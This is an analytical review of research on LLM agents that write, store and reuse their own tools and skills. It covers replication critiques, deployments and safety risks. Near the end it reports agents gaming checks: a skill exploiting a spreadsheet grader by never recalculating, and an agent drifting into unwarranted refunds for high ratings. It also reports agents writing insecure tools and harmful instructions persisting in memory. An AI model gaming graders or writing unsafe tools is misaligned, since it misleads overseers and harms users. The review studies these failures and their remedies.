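On the MATH competition problems, TroVE's accuracy averaged 20% over seven subjects, compared with 12% for the same model without tools. Wang and colleagues also had the model write a tool for each problem without sharing it between problems, and accuracy averaged 18%. So even in the original results, most of the gain on MATH didn't need a shared library. The library looked more useful for questions about images, where accuracy was 37% without tools, 16% with unshared tools and 44% with TroVE.

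### How much reuse was there?

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on MATH and got scores within two points of the published ones. They counted a tool as reused once if it appeared in two correct solutions, twice if it appeared in three, and so on. They ignored import statements, which load standard Python modules, because the model would probably write those anyway.

The final libraries contained 15 functions, all in three of the seven subjects. Correct solutions reused only two of them, `is_perfect_square` once and `is_prime` twice, for a total of three reuses in 3,201 problems. Wang and colleagues had reported seven tools in geometry and eight in intermediate algebra. The new run produced no functions in either subject, so the original counts probably included import statements.

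Next, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues took away the model's access to the library but kept the 15 attempts, with eight programs in ordinary Python and seven that created a function. The table gives the best of five runs:

| Subject | TroVE as published | TroVE run again | No library, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and probability | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| Geometry | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Intermediate algebra | 11% | 13% | 15% |
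| Number theory | 25% | 27% | 31% |

Without its library, TroVE did about as well, and averaged over the five runs, it did significantly better in two of the four subjects. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues concluded that the gains came from making many attempts and choosing the answer that most of them produced.

Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. The published 12% for the model without tools seems to come from a single attempt per problem. With 15 attempts per problem and a vote, the same model reached 24%, while TroVE reached 22% in their rerun.

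They also found that TroVE's code didn't match its description. It chose a winner from each group of five programs and then chose among the three winners, instead of taking one vote over all 15. Fixing this raised TroVE to 25%, but its one-point lead wasn't statistically significant. If the test without a library used the same code, it had an unfair advantage, because voting within its groups of seven and eight would be more reliable than voting within groups of five. I expect the library neither helped nor hurt on MATH.

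Sesterhenn and colleagues also gave the model 15 attempts on three sets of questions about tables. It scored 46%, 25% and 15%, compared with the 47%, 21% and 18% published for TroVE. They ran each test only once, and this isn't an independent replication because Berlot-Attwell worked on both papers. They didn't repeat the image questions, where the case for the library was strongest.

### LEGO-Prover: lemmas that help only once

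LEGO-Prover, also from 2024, turns a proof written in English into a formal one that the program Isabelle can check. Its tools are lemmas, small proved results that can be used as steps in a larger proof. One group of processes, the prover, lists lemmas that might help, retrieves stored ones and writes the proof. Another group, the evolver, runs in parallel. It tries to prove the lemmas the prover listed, retries those that failed and makes stored lemmas more general.

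LEGO-Prover wrote over 20,000 lemmas for miniF2F, a set of competition problems. In the published logs of its successful attempts, only 1,233 of those lemmas reached the prover, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. If we also count lemmas that kept their name but changed in content, the total is six, and none appeared in more than two solutions.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested for less visible kinds of reuse by giving every problem its own library. With this change, LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer than the full system. They suggest that LEGO-Prover benefits mainly from self-correction, since the evolver keeps retrying lemmas that failed. But the test covered only 12 problems, which gave the full system few chances to share anything between problems.

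### Can a lemma help as an example?

The LEGO-Prover paper argued that many lemmas help as examples, even when the prover can't use them as they are. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) therefore distinguishes direct reuse, in which a later solution contains the stored lemma itself, from soft or indirect reuse, in which the model adapts it.

They measure indirect use by how much of a lemma survives in a solution:

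overlap = 1 − (words deleted or replaced) / (words in the lemma)

If a lemma has 20 words and a solution contains 17 of them in the same order, the overlap is 85%. Extra words in the solution don't lower the percentage, because a lemma is usually only a small part of a proof.

Lemmas shown to LEGO-Prover's prover overlapped strongly with a solution more often than lemmas it wasn't shown, so the prover did adapt them. But the lemmas it was shown were no more likely than the others to overlap with two different solutions, so LEGO-Prover was writing lemmas that each helped with only one problem.

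The measure misses cases where a model borrows an idea and expresses it in different words. Comparing accuracy at equal compute can capture them, because it includes every way a library might help.

### The comparison at equal cost

The baseline was Draft-Sketch-Prove, an earlier system that writes formal proofs directly and has no library. The original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts, but this left out the evolver's work. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. These are the shares of problems solved:

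| Model and test problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, a fifth | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, a tenth | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, a tenth | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover loses its lead over Draft-Sketch-Prove when both methods cost the same to run. Equalizing costs by giving LEGO-Prover fewer attempts could be unfair, since a library needs time to grow, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also tried giving Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts instead. Draft-Sketch-Prove stayed level or ahead throughout, although they couldn't afford the full comparison with o3-mini.

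A tenth of the test set is only about 24 problems, so the last two rows are weak evidence. The new GPT-4o mini runs may not have shown LEGO-Prover at its best. They scored 25.8%, whereas LEGO-Prover's team had reported 45.5% with the older GPT-3.5, and nobody has explained why the better model did worse. Neither original team seems to have published a reply, although Zhiruo Wang, who led the work on TroVE, discussed the first critique with the researchers before publication.

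Reuse was also low in *DynaSaur* (2024), an agent that writes its actions as Python functions and keeps them. It did very well on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that its developers reported little direct reuse and suggested ordering the tasks better. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that extra computation explains the strong results, because the comparison allowed every agent 20 steps without accounting for how much computation each step used.

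### Do later systems answer the critique?

Reported reuse is much higher in some later systems, including Test-Time Tool Evolution. In *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the library holds specialised agents, each with a role, a set of tools, a stopping condition and a check. A managing model splits up each task and gives the parts to stored or new agents. Between 79% and 86% of the agents it used came from the library.

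That figure isn't comparable with the counts for TroVE. If an agent makes ten tools, uses each one once, and then uses one of them another 90 times, the reuse rate by LAGO's measure is 90%, because 90 of the 100 uses drew on the library, even though only 10% of the tools were reused.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their rate measures how often the system retrieves an agent, not whether its content helps. They also tested this on 50 software problems. The full system solved 30, a version with the reused agents' content shuffled solved 28, and a version with no library solved 24. At face value, most of the library's benefit remained after the content was shuffled. But each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the experiment can't establish whether the content helps.

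*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) counts model calls. Its library adds one or two calls per round, and the method improves faster and with fewer attempts than methods that just use more computation on each problem. But the number of attempts is a poor measure of computation. If an ordinary attempt takes one call, adding one or two would double or triple the calls it needs.

A tool can also be worth making even if no later task reuses it. Live-SWE-agent is designed to make tools for the task at hand, and TroVE's unshared tools helped on MATH. This is a good argument for letting agents write tools, but not for saving those tools for later tasks.

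The best defence of libraries is that MATH was a poor test of reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that its problems are too varied, and that standard Python modules already cover what they share. In LATM, every problem of a given type needed the same function and the cheaper model had to call it, so reuse clearly caused much of the improvement. A company that receives the same supplier's spreadsheet every month has a task more like LATM's problems than MATH's.

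### An experiment that would separate the causes

A good test would run the same model on the same tasks under four conditions. Each would get the same total budget, including the cost of writing, checking and searching for tools:

- **Full library:** the agent makes tools and keeps them.
- **Emptied library:** the agent makes tools, but the software deletes them after each task.
- **Irrelevant library:** the agent gets the same number of stored tools, of similar length, from unrelated work.
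- **No tools:** the agent spends the whole budget on more attempts and a vote.

Suppose a single attempt without tools succeeds on 40% of tasks and the full library succeeds on 60%. A typical paper would report a gain of 20 points. If more attempts alone reach 50% and the emptied library reaches 52%, then 10 points come from extra computation, 2 from making tools and 8 from keeping them. If the irrelevant library also reaches 60%, those 8 points don't come from the content of the stored tools.

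The tasks should include some that share a structure and some that don't. If reuse causes the improvement, the agent should do better with the full library than with the emptied one on spreadsheets from ten suppliers who all use three rows per product, but not on ten unrelated jobs. Reliably detecting an 8-point difference would take about 600 tasks per condition if the samples were independent, though running the same tasks in every condition could reduce that number.

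The published studies include only some of these controls:

| Study | Equal computation | Tools not shared between tasks | Irrelevant content | Tasks chosen to share structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, TroVE | No | Yes | No | No |
| Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, TroVE without a library | Yes, 15 attempts | Yes | No | No |
| Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, LEGO-Prover with separate libraries | Same attempts, not same cost | Yes | No | No |
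| Sesterhenn and colleagues | Yes, 15 calls | No tools at all | No | No |
| Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, comparison at equal cost | Yes, by cost | A different system with no library | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues | No | Library switched off | Partly, by shuffling | No |

Two studies described earlier address some of these gaps. The study of AI data scientists included a control text of the same length as the skills, and CREATOR's reuse test used questions that shared a method. To test for reuse properly, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose building a set of artificial tasks from a known library. Researchers could then check whether an agent finds the tools the tasks share.

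## Where has this been tried and put to use?

Saving a tool makes sense when the same job comes back, when the surroundings don't change too fast, and when something can tell the agent whether the tool works. Settings differ a lot in these respects:

| Setting | What the agent writes | What checks it | How often tasks repeat | How fast the setting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Functions that operate one site, such as a product search | A trial run, which a model judges | Often, on a site with many users | With every redesign |
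| Scientific software | A function that runs published code | A trial run, and sometimes a scientist | It depends on the laboratory | Slowly, if the version stays fixed |
| Questions and calculations | Small general programs, such as an equation solver | Tests that the model writes, and a second model's review | Methods recur, though questions don't | Hardly at all in mathematics |
| Office work | A skill package made from a demonstration | The user | As often as the user does the job | With updates to the applications |
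| Warehouse alarms | One function for each step of a written procedure | Past cases with known answers | Constantly | Occasionally, when a data source changes |

Systems from 2023 mostly played games, as Voyager did, or solved short reasoning problems, as LATM did. Later work has moved closer to ordinary users, and some of it is now in daily use.

### Websites

Thousands of different shopping requests begin with the same search box, so an agent that has worked out the search box once shouldn't have to do it again. Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, had an agent explore each site before it received any tasks:

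1. **Proposing.** GPT-4o reads the page and suggests a short, reusable skill that the library doesn't have yet.
2. **Practising.** The agent tries it. A model looks at the actions and screenshots and judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. **Writing.** GPT-4o turns a successful attempt into a Python function that operates the browser.
4. **Testing.** The software runs the function. If the function needs inputs, GPT-4o makes some up. Errors lead to another round of debugging.

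The agent went through 160 rounds on each site, trying a new skill or testing an old one in each round. An agent can learn some details of a site only by trying things. One function identifies a pill on Drugs.com from its imprint, colour and shape. The function's notes record that the first version failed because several buttons matched "Search", and that the agent then found a more specific way to pick out the right one.

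On WebArena, the benchmark of realistic websites, the skills raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. The smaller GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 9.2% to 14.1% when it used the skills GPT-4o had written. On four live websites, GPT-4o's rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, which works out at 32 of 57 tasks instead of 23. Five of the nine extra successes came from the drug site. The skills did not change the score on a car site, although in four of its nine tasks the agent used them to reach the right page before failing at the last steps.

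The self-made functions did about as well as official programming interfaces on sites where the official interfaces are limited. They did worse on GitLab and the map site, where the official interfaces are good. Agents sometimes overlooked a skill they needed. One agent that was asked to save a hamburger recipe never called the function for searching recipes by cuisine, presumably because a hamburger isn't a cuisine.

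Exploring a site in advance is a lot of work if users rarely visit it. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI, a web agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that instead learns from users' tasks as they arrive. When a model judges that a task has succeeded, ASI writes functions for the reusable parts and repeats the task using them.

When ASI repeats a session to test new skills, it deletes every ordinary action after the last call to one of them and makes the agent finish the task itself. Otherwise, if the agent had originally searched a shop's reviews and reported the answer, 2, a full replay with the new search function would still end by reporting 2, even if the function had found nothing. ASI keeps a skill only if the agent called it, the call changed the page, and the judge accepts the result.

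ASI succeeded on 40.4% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 32.7% for the same agent without skills and 36.3% for an agent that saved its lessons as text. (The 23.5% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative, so it is the same gain of 7.7 points.) A test on the shopping site separates the effect of checking skills from the effect of writing them as code:

| Skills | How the agent gets them | Success rate |
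|---|---|---|
| Unchecked text | As reading matter | 32.6% |
| Checked programs | As reading matter | 36.4% |
| Checked programs, rewritten as text | As reading matter | 39.0% |
| Checked programs | As actions it can call | 40.1% |

The agent without skills also scored 32.6% on this site, so the unchecked text didn't raise the score. Checking accounts for most of the improvement, and changing the skills from text to callable code adds only 1.1 points. Code still helps indirectly, because an agent can check a program by running it, which it can't do with a written lesson. Code also saves steps. When a user asked for new billing and shipping addresses, ASI needed 4 steps and the text-based agent needed 27, while the agent without skills hadn't finished when it reached the 50-step limit.

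### What happens when a site changes?

Neither study followed a site over time. The nearest thing is a test in which Wang and colleagues moved ASI's skills from WebArena's imitation sites to real ones, with ten information-seeking tasks on each:

| Real site | No skills | ASI's old skills | Old skills, with updates allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (shopping) | 80.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Reddit | 40.0% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
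| Google Maps | 63.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The skill for searching products also worked on Target, but the skill for sorting them didn't, because it chose from a drop-down menu and Target shows its sort options in a sidebar. Agents usually noticed such mismatches and didn't use the skill. Letting them revise their skills reduced the average number of steps per task by less than one and didn't raise the success rate on any site.

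This is encouraging, though a completely different site is much easier for an agent to notice than a redesign that moves one button. Many of SkillWeaver's functions find buttons by their labels, so a new label would probably stop them with an error, and the agent could go back to clicking. A function that reads the wrong column without raising an error would be worse.

The live tests also avoided most of what could go wrong. Zheng and colleagues checked every action by hand before the agent carried it out. Wang and colleagues left out purchases, password changes and other actions the agent couldn't undo. Both studies used models from 2024, so we can't infer much about current agents from their success rates.

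### Science and medicine

Scientists often publish the code behind a paper, but installing and running it can take a specialist days. In *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025), Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues had an agent, ToolMaker, do this work. A person supplies a one-sentence task, the address of the code, and a list of inputs with an example of each. ToolMaker returns a Python function and a container, a packaged copy of the software environment in which the function runs:

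1. An agent downloads the code, reads its documentation and installs what it needs. The system saves a snapshot of the result.
2. The agent explores the code, and GPT-4o writes a plan and a first version of the function.
3. The software runs the function on the example inputs. GPT-4o judges whether the output looks plausible, since it doesn't have the right answer.
4. If the output looks wrong, an agent looks for the cause and GPT-4o rewrites the function. The software returns to the snapshot before the next run, so files left over from a failed attempt can't affect it.

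One tool made by ToolMaker trains a program to predict a biological marker from images of tissue. ToolMaker needed nine rounds of correction to get it right, partly because it had to work out that the images needed processing before training could start. The tool cost $2.27 to make.

The researchers tested 15 such tasks, most of them medical, with inputs that ToolMaker hadn't seen. A tool counted as correct only if it passed every test. ToolMaker got 12 right at an average cost of $0.94. OpenHands, a general software agent using the same model, got 3 right at $0.15 each. In seven cases, its installation failed before the tool could run.

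One of ToolMaker's three failures shows how much a tool depends on the example used to make it. A protein analysis tool failed when a sequence contained a symbol for a hidden element, because the example sequence had no such symbol. When Wölflein and colleagues added the symbol to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. The Norvik parser has the same weakness, because its author has seen only one file.

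Published code suits this method because it doesn't change if the user keeps to one version. The researchers also chose projects they had managed to install themselves, so 80% is probably too high for scientific code in general. They measured whether the tools worked, not how often anyone used them afterwards.

Many scientific jobs don't come with a single project that does what the scientist wants. CASCADE, from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CASCADE*, looks for examples on the web, combines them into a program, and runs three debugging agents in parallel if the program fails. The researchers tested it on 116 tasks in materials science and chemistry, such as retrieving data on a compound or simulating its properties:

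| Model | One attempt | Web search and debugging | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.4% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| o3 | 23.1% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.8% | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6.4% | 5.7% | 19.9% |

The paper's summary compares 93.3% with 35.4%, but nearly all of that difference comes from letting GPT-5 run searches and fix its errors, as any coding agent now does. CASCADE itself adds 3.5 points with GPT-5. Its average gain across the nine models tested is 17.5 points, so it helped weaker models more, apart from the very weakest. For today's models, I expect a gain closer to 3.5 points.

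Huang and colleagues switched CASCADE's memory off for this benchmark, so the results don't measure reuse. Their evidence for reuse is one demonstration. While CASCADE was calculating the voltage of a battery material, a scientist told it to build one of the structures by removing lithium from another instead of fetching it from a database. CASCADE saved the advice and, in a new conversation, applied the same method with four different prediction models and reproduced a published result. CASCADE saves to memory when a user marks an answer as satisfactory, so users have some say in what it keeps.

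CASCADE also worked in a real laboratory, with undocumented in-house software that no model could have seen in training. It read the source code to learn how to submit an experiment. When a function for balancing the ingredients was faulty, it did the calculation itself. The staff checked its code before the machines ran. They later gave it measurements from the sample, and its analysis ran about 60 times faster than the laboratory's own program and fitted the data slightly better. These are single cases that the developers chose, but they show an agent using tools it can't have memorised.

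### General assistants and questions about images

An assistant that takes any request may not see the same one twice, so it can only reuse more general pieces, such as a program that reads a certain type of file. Alita, an assistant from 2025, starts with very few tools and builds the rest from open-source code. It packages them as servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so it can call them again later. According to *Phronix* (2026), Alita answered 75.15% of questions correctly on the first attempt on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

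That was a strong result, but we can't tell from a single score how much of it came from making tools or from reusing them. Alita can search the web for code, and because GAIA's questions are varied, a tool made for one question may not be useful again.

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes UCT, a system that answers questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, many of them about images. When the agent needs a tool that doesn't exist, it sends a request to a separate process, which keeps programming details out of the conversation about the question. A model in that process writes the tool and a test, a sandbox runs them, and a second model reviews the code. The agent can use the tool once it passes the test and the review. Between sessions, another process merges similar tools and deletes those that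 are rarely used or often fail.

UCT raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score on 959 problems from 60.2% to 83.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 21 points. The agent used 77.1% of the library's 207 tools at least ten times, while the share in Test-Time Tool Evolution was at most 41%.

The comparison favors UCT because its developers built the initial library beforehand from a very large collection of internet questions, and the clean-up had already removed rarely used tools. The rate therefore applies to a mature library, not to the tools an agent makes on its first thousand problems. Still, 77.1% of 207 tools is about 160 tools with ten uses each, or at least 1.7 uses per problem, so the agent clearly relied on them.

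Some of the 23-point gain comes from hand-made tools rather than self-made ones. UCT was given tools for zooming into images, searching the web and reading pages, while the baseline had no tools. The other baselines are also odd. An agent with a plain code interpreter scored 30.4% on the science questions, while Qwen3-VL without any tools scored 78.8%. An interpreter shouldn't lower the score that much, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

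A further test adds UCT's parts one at a time. The overall score rises from 60.2% to 69.1% with tool-making, to 77.3% when a second model reviews the code, and to 83.2% with the clean-up between sessions. These gains suggest that reviewing and tidying a library both help, but the evidence for reviewing is less certain. The scores for tool-making without the reviewer match those of a rival method, CRAFT, to the last digit in mathematics, in science and overall, so they may not come from a separate experiment. The 5.9-point gain from the clean-up doesn't depend on those scores.

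### Products that turn work into skills

OpenAI added a feature called Record & Replay to its Codex application for the Mac on 18 June 2026. A user turns it on and does a job once while Codex records it, and Codex then writes a skill that repeats the process. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex can now watch you work once and repeat the task* gives the example of uploading a video to YouTube with its description, thumbnail and subtitles. At launch, OpenAI didn't offer the feature in the EU, the UK or Switzerland.

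Codex turns the recording into an ordinary skill package. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Record and Replay* that the user can read and edit this package, and that other agents that support the format, such as Claude Code, can read it too. Codex only has to write the skill, because the user has already noticed that the job recurs and shown how to do it. This avoids the hardest part of discovery. Codex still has to guess which details will stay the same each time the job is done. The title of the video will change next time, while the channel probably won't, but Codex can't determine either from one recording.

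Nous Research's Hermes and Anthropic's skill-creator leave more of the writing to the agent. Skills that agents wrote with skill-creator did much worse than human-written ones in SkillsBench and SkillLearnBench, but those agents had no person to correct them.

Warp, a company that makes software for programmers, builds agents that improve by learning from people's corrections. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) traces this to an agent that reviewed code inside the company. Engineers complained that its comments were unhelpful, so the team rewrote its instructions by hand after each kind of failure. This worked but took too much time. They concluded that the underlying problem was that engineers' feedback disappeared at the end of each session, so the agent repeated the same mistakes in the next.

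Warp built an inner skill and an outer skill. The inner skill contains the knowledge and instructions for commenting on code changes, and the agent follows it whenever someone proposes a change. People react to the agent's comments, and the outer skill uses their reactions to improve the inner one. Warp has since applied the same pattern to an agent that sorts incoming problem reports.

This approach suits code review well because engineers already read every comment and can judge whether it is helpful, which no test can do. Their feedback also gives the model outside information, which it lacks when it rewrites a skill on its own. The account comes from Anthropic, which sells Warp the model, so I treat it more as a description of a sensible design than as evidence of how well the design works.

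### Tools built before the agent goes to work

The most detailed figures from daily operation come from Amazon. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles alarms on a warehouse's loading docks, where a fault in one machine can hold up the others within minutes. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decisions and 19 possible actions. For instance, before it shuts down a robot with a faulty suction cup, it has to check whether the remaining robots can handle the work.

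In the original system, an assistant agent wrote new code for every decision in order to fetch and interpret the data. An alarm involves three to ten decisions, and the hardest ones took over 100 calls to the model. Nearly all of this work was the same from one alarm to the next. The researchers therefore had a stronger model, GLM-4.7, write one tool for each decision before deployment:

1. An agent works through three past cases using live data sources. Its record shows what the data really looks like, including details that the written procedure leaves out.
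2. GLM-4.7 reads the procedure and this record, then writes the tool.
3. The software runs the tool on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers.
4. If it gets any wrong, the model writes a short diagnosis and a new version, up to three times. The best version goes into the library.

The researchers then tested each tool on a separate set of cases of about the same size. A tool passed only if it got every one right:

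| What GLM-4.7 had to work with | Tools that passed |
|---|---|
| The written procedure | 75.7% |
| The procedure and the record of real cases | 84.9% |
| The procedure and the repair rounds | 89.3% |
| All three | 94.5% |

These results are much better than those of Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, whose agents wrote tools that nearly always failed every hidden test. The models were different, but Amazon's tool-maker was also better prepared, because it had seen the data and had many correct answers to compare with. Weaker models did worse even with the same help, and the smallest, GLM-4.7 Flash, reached only 65.8%.

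In the library that Amazon deployed, 42 of the 44 tools had perfect scores. The failures came mostly from the instructions. Three of the four difficult decisions involved unusual data that neither the procedure nor the examples covered, and the fourth had an ambiguous time window. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, adding examples and clarifying the text raised the pass rate to 99.9%. Only someone who knew what the procedure was meant to do could clarify the text.

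The tools made the agent faster and more accurate. With Qwen3 32B, the median time per alarm fell by 42%. Because the tools return short answers, the main agent could then call them without the assistant. In a controlled test with another model, GLM-4.5-Air, this change cut the median time by a further 62%, though the time for the slowest 1% of alarms fell by only 30%. Amazon hasn't published the times in seconds.

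On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. The GLM-4.5-Air result is the 53% reduction given in the paper's summary. It amounts to about 13 fewer mistakes, a useful gain because a mistake can stop a machine. The old system had sometimes measured something slightly different from what the procedure required, or reached the right conclusion but reported it wrongly.

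Writing the whole library took about 800,000 tokens, and using it saves nearly 8,800 output tokens per alarm with Qwen3 32B, so it reaches the break-even point after about 91 alarms. Even if the stronger model's tokens cost ten times as much, that point would be around 900 alarms, and the tools have already handled more than 5,000. This calculation leaves out the human work of preparing the answers. Experts had to explain the logic of every decision, and the researchers programmed that logic once for historical data to label the cases. Later tools may need less of this work, since a version without labelled cases still reached 91.6%.

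### How the warehouse tools cope with change

A fixed tool can go out of date. This happened when one data source silently switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. The tool didn't crash, but a separate monitoring agent, which reads the tools' logs in batches, detected the shift in values. In another case, a field had a different type in the live data than in the test data. The old agent's improvised code had adapted to this without anyone knowing, while the tool stopped with the same error each time, which made the cause easy to find.

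When the monitoring agent flags a tool, the system writes and tests a new version, which a person reviews before it goes live. If a tool fails while an alarm is waiting, the agent writes code for that one decision instead. Kujanpää and colleagues trained the agent partly on examples without tools so that it would keep this ability. With all its tools switched off, it still got 96.9% of the alarms right, compared with 97.2% for an agent that had never had tools.

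This is one procedure in one kind of warehouse. The agent also has less freedom than the term "self-evolving" suggests. The written procedure determines which tools should exist, so the agent never has to work out for itself which ones are missing.

### What the successful settings share

All of these systems run a new tool before relying on it, and the better results come with checks that a faulty tool is less likely to pass. Amazon could check tools against known answers. ASI removed the last steps of the agent's earlier solution and made the agent finish the task without them. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues similarly find that the evidence is strongest where a system changes a particular skill and tests the change. They find weaker evidence for large collections in which many skills, search methods and judges interact, because it is then hard to tell what caused a later success.

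Repetition also matters, but the whole task doesn't have to repeat. The 44 warehouse decisions recur exactly, whereas web tasks share only steps such as a search or a form. The more exact the repetition, the less the agent has to guess about when a tool applies. Stability helps for the same reason, although the warehouse example shows that a tool can keep working through changes if something monitors its output.

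In most of the systems closest to real use, people also decide what the tool should do. A scientist defines ToolMaker's task, a Codex user demonstrates the job, and Amazon's experts write the procedure. Agents that choose for themselves what to build, such as SkillWeaver and UCT, have been tested mainly on benchmarks. This may partly reflect caution, since companies will naturally start where they can check the work and know whom to ask when a tool is wrong.

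## What are the security and safety risks?

If an agent saves the parser that turned "1.250" into 1.25 euros, the mistake recurs with every later list from Norvik. Another skill may use those prices to value the company's stock, and other offices may copy the folder. If five offices each load one list a month, the parser affects 60 lists in a year. Correcting it prevents new errors, but someone still has to find and repair the prices already in the database.

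Attacks can last longer for the same reason. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that resetting an ordinary agent removes the effects of a harmful instruction on its session, but an agent that learns may already have written the instruction into its memory or a tool. They also argue that a dangerous tool stays in the library once it proves useful. An operator can delete the file, so their term "irreversible" is too strong, but operators have little reason to delete a tool that seems to work.

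Persistence also makes mistakes easier to fix. A saved tool tends to fail the same way every time, as one of Amazon's warehouse tools did, and a single correction fixes all later uses. An agent that writes new code for every task can make a different mistake each time.

Discussions of these risks often treat three problems as one: accidental flaws in the agent's own code, skills that save a shortcut around a check, and malicious skills from other people. A scanner for malicious code won't detect a shortcut, and a better test of the task won't necessarily reveal a security flaw.

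### Accidental flaws in the agent's own tools

The best-known test is by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They wrote 25 cases, each about a different type of security weakness, with two similar tasks per case. The first is harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent may make a tool for it. In the second, security matters, because someone may have built the archive to overwrite files outside the folder. A model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the agent handled the second task unsafely, and whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the agent used it:

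| Model | Unsafe in total | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The average rate of 65.5% is a better figure to quote than the "over 76%" in the paper's introduction. The highest result was 76%, from 19 of 25 cases with GPT-4o.

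Nearly half of the unsafe outcomes involved a tool that was not itself flawed, so an admission check that looks only at the tool would miss them. A tool can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

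These rates don't show how much harm comes from keeping tools. The results don't include agents that solved the second task without a stored tool, and such agents might have written equally unsafe code on the spot. The researchers also designed the cases to expose weaknesses, so ordinary work should go wrong less often. (In a separate test, agents refused outside code with hidden malicious parts at most 7.28% of the time.)

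*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats the test of self-made tools on 11 newer models, again with 25 cases and the same judge. The unsafe rate ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and averaged 43%. This is lower than before, but the new test counts a case only if the agent reuses its stored tool and the outcome is unsafe, which may be a narrower measure. The report's rate of zero before the agents could store tools is not a real baseline, because an agent with no stored tools can't reuse one. These models are now about a year old.

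Reminding agents to treat their own tools as potentially unsafe helped a little. Across the ten models with published results, the average fell from 43% to 35%. Half of that improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro, which fell from 56% to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 40%, and Kimi K2 rose from 40% to 52%.

### Skills that encode a shortcut

An agent can also learn a procedure that satisfies a check without doing the task. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a case from an earlier version of its system, which rewrites skills to raise an agent's score on a benchmark. The benchmark asks agents to repair spreadsheets, but its grader read the value the spreadsheet program had last computed and stored with each formula, and didn't recalculate. The system detected this and wrote a skill telling agents to repair each formula's text and never recalculate. The stored values could then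 pass whether or not the new formulas were right.

No one attacked this system, and the code in such a skill can be secure. The skill also scores well on the test used to judge it, so more testing with the same grader would only strengthen the case for keeping it.

Saved experience can have the same effect when the check is a customer's rating. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered earlier cases. The agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60. Shortly before then, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to favour refunds. In the 2026 repeat, which gave agents ten invented service histories, ten of the 11 models behaved unsafely in 90% to 100% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These agents stored memories rather than skills, but a skill written from the same records could easily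 contain the same lesson.

The most direct remedy is a better check. Huang and colleagues' grader now recalculates every formula. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives credit for a web page element only if all its layout values are correct, so a program that always outputs the most common value fails. Its developers also tried to defeat their own checks before using them.

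Another remedy is to read the skill for signs of a shortcut. In *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate agent session reviews each new skill without seeing the writer's reasoning. It rejects skills that contain values copied from the practice task or claims that the recorded attempts don't support. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on unseen versions of 83 SkillsBench tasks was 56.8% with the system's skills, 43.6% with human-written skills and 29.9% with no skills. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how many shortcuts the review caught, but they do suggest that strict review is compatible with useful skills. Researchers for *SkillRevise* (2026) inspected a sample of saved skills by hand for answers and one-off shortcuts, which takes more human time.

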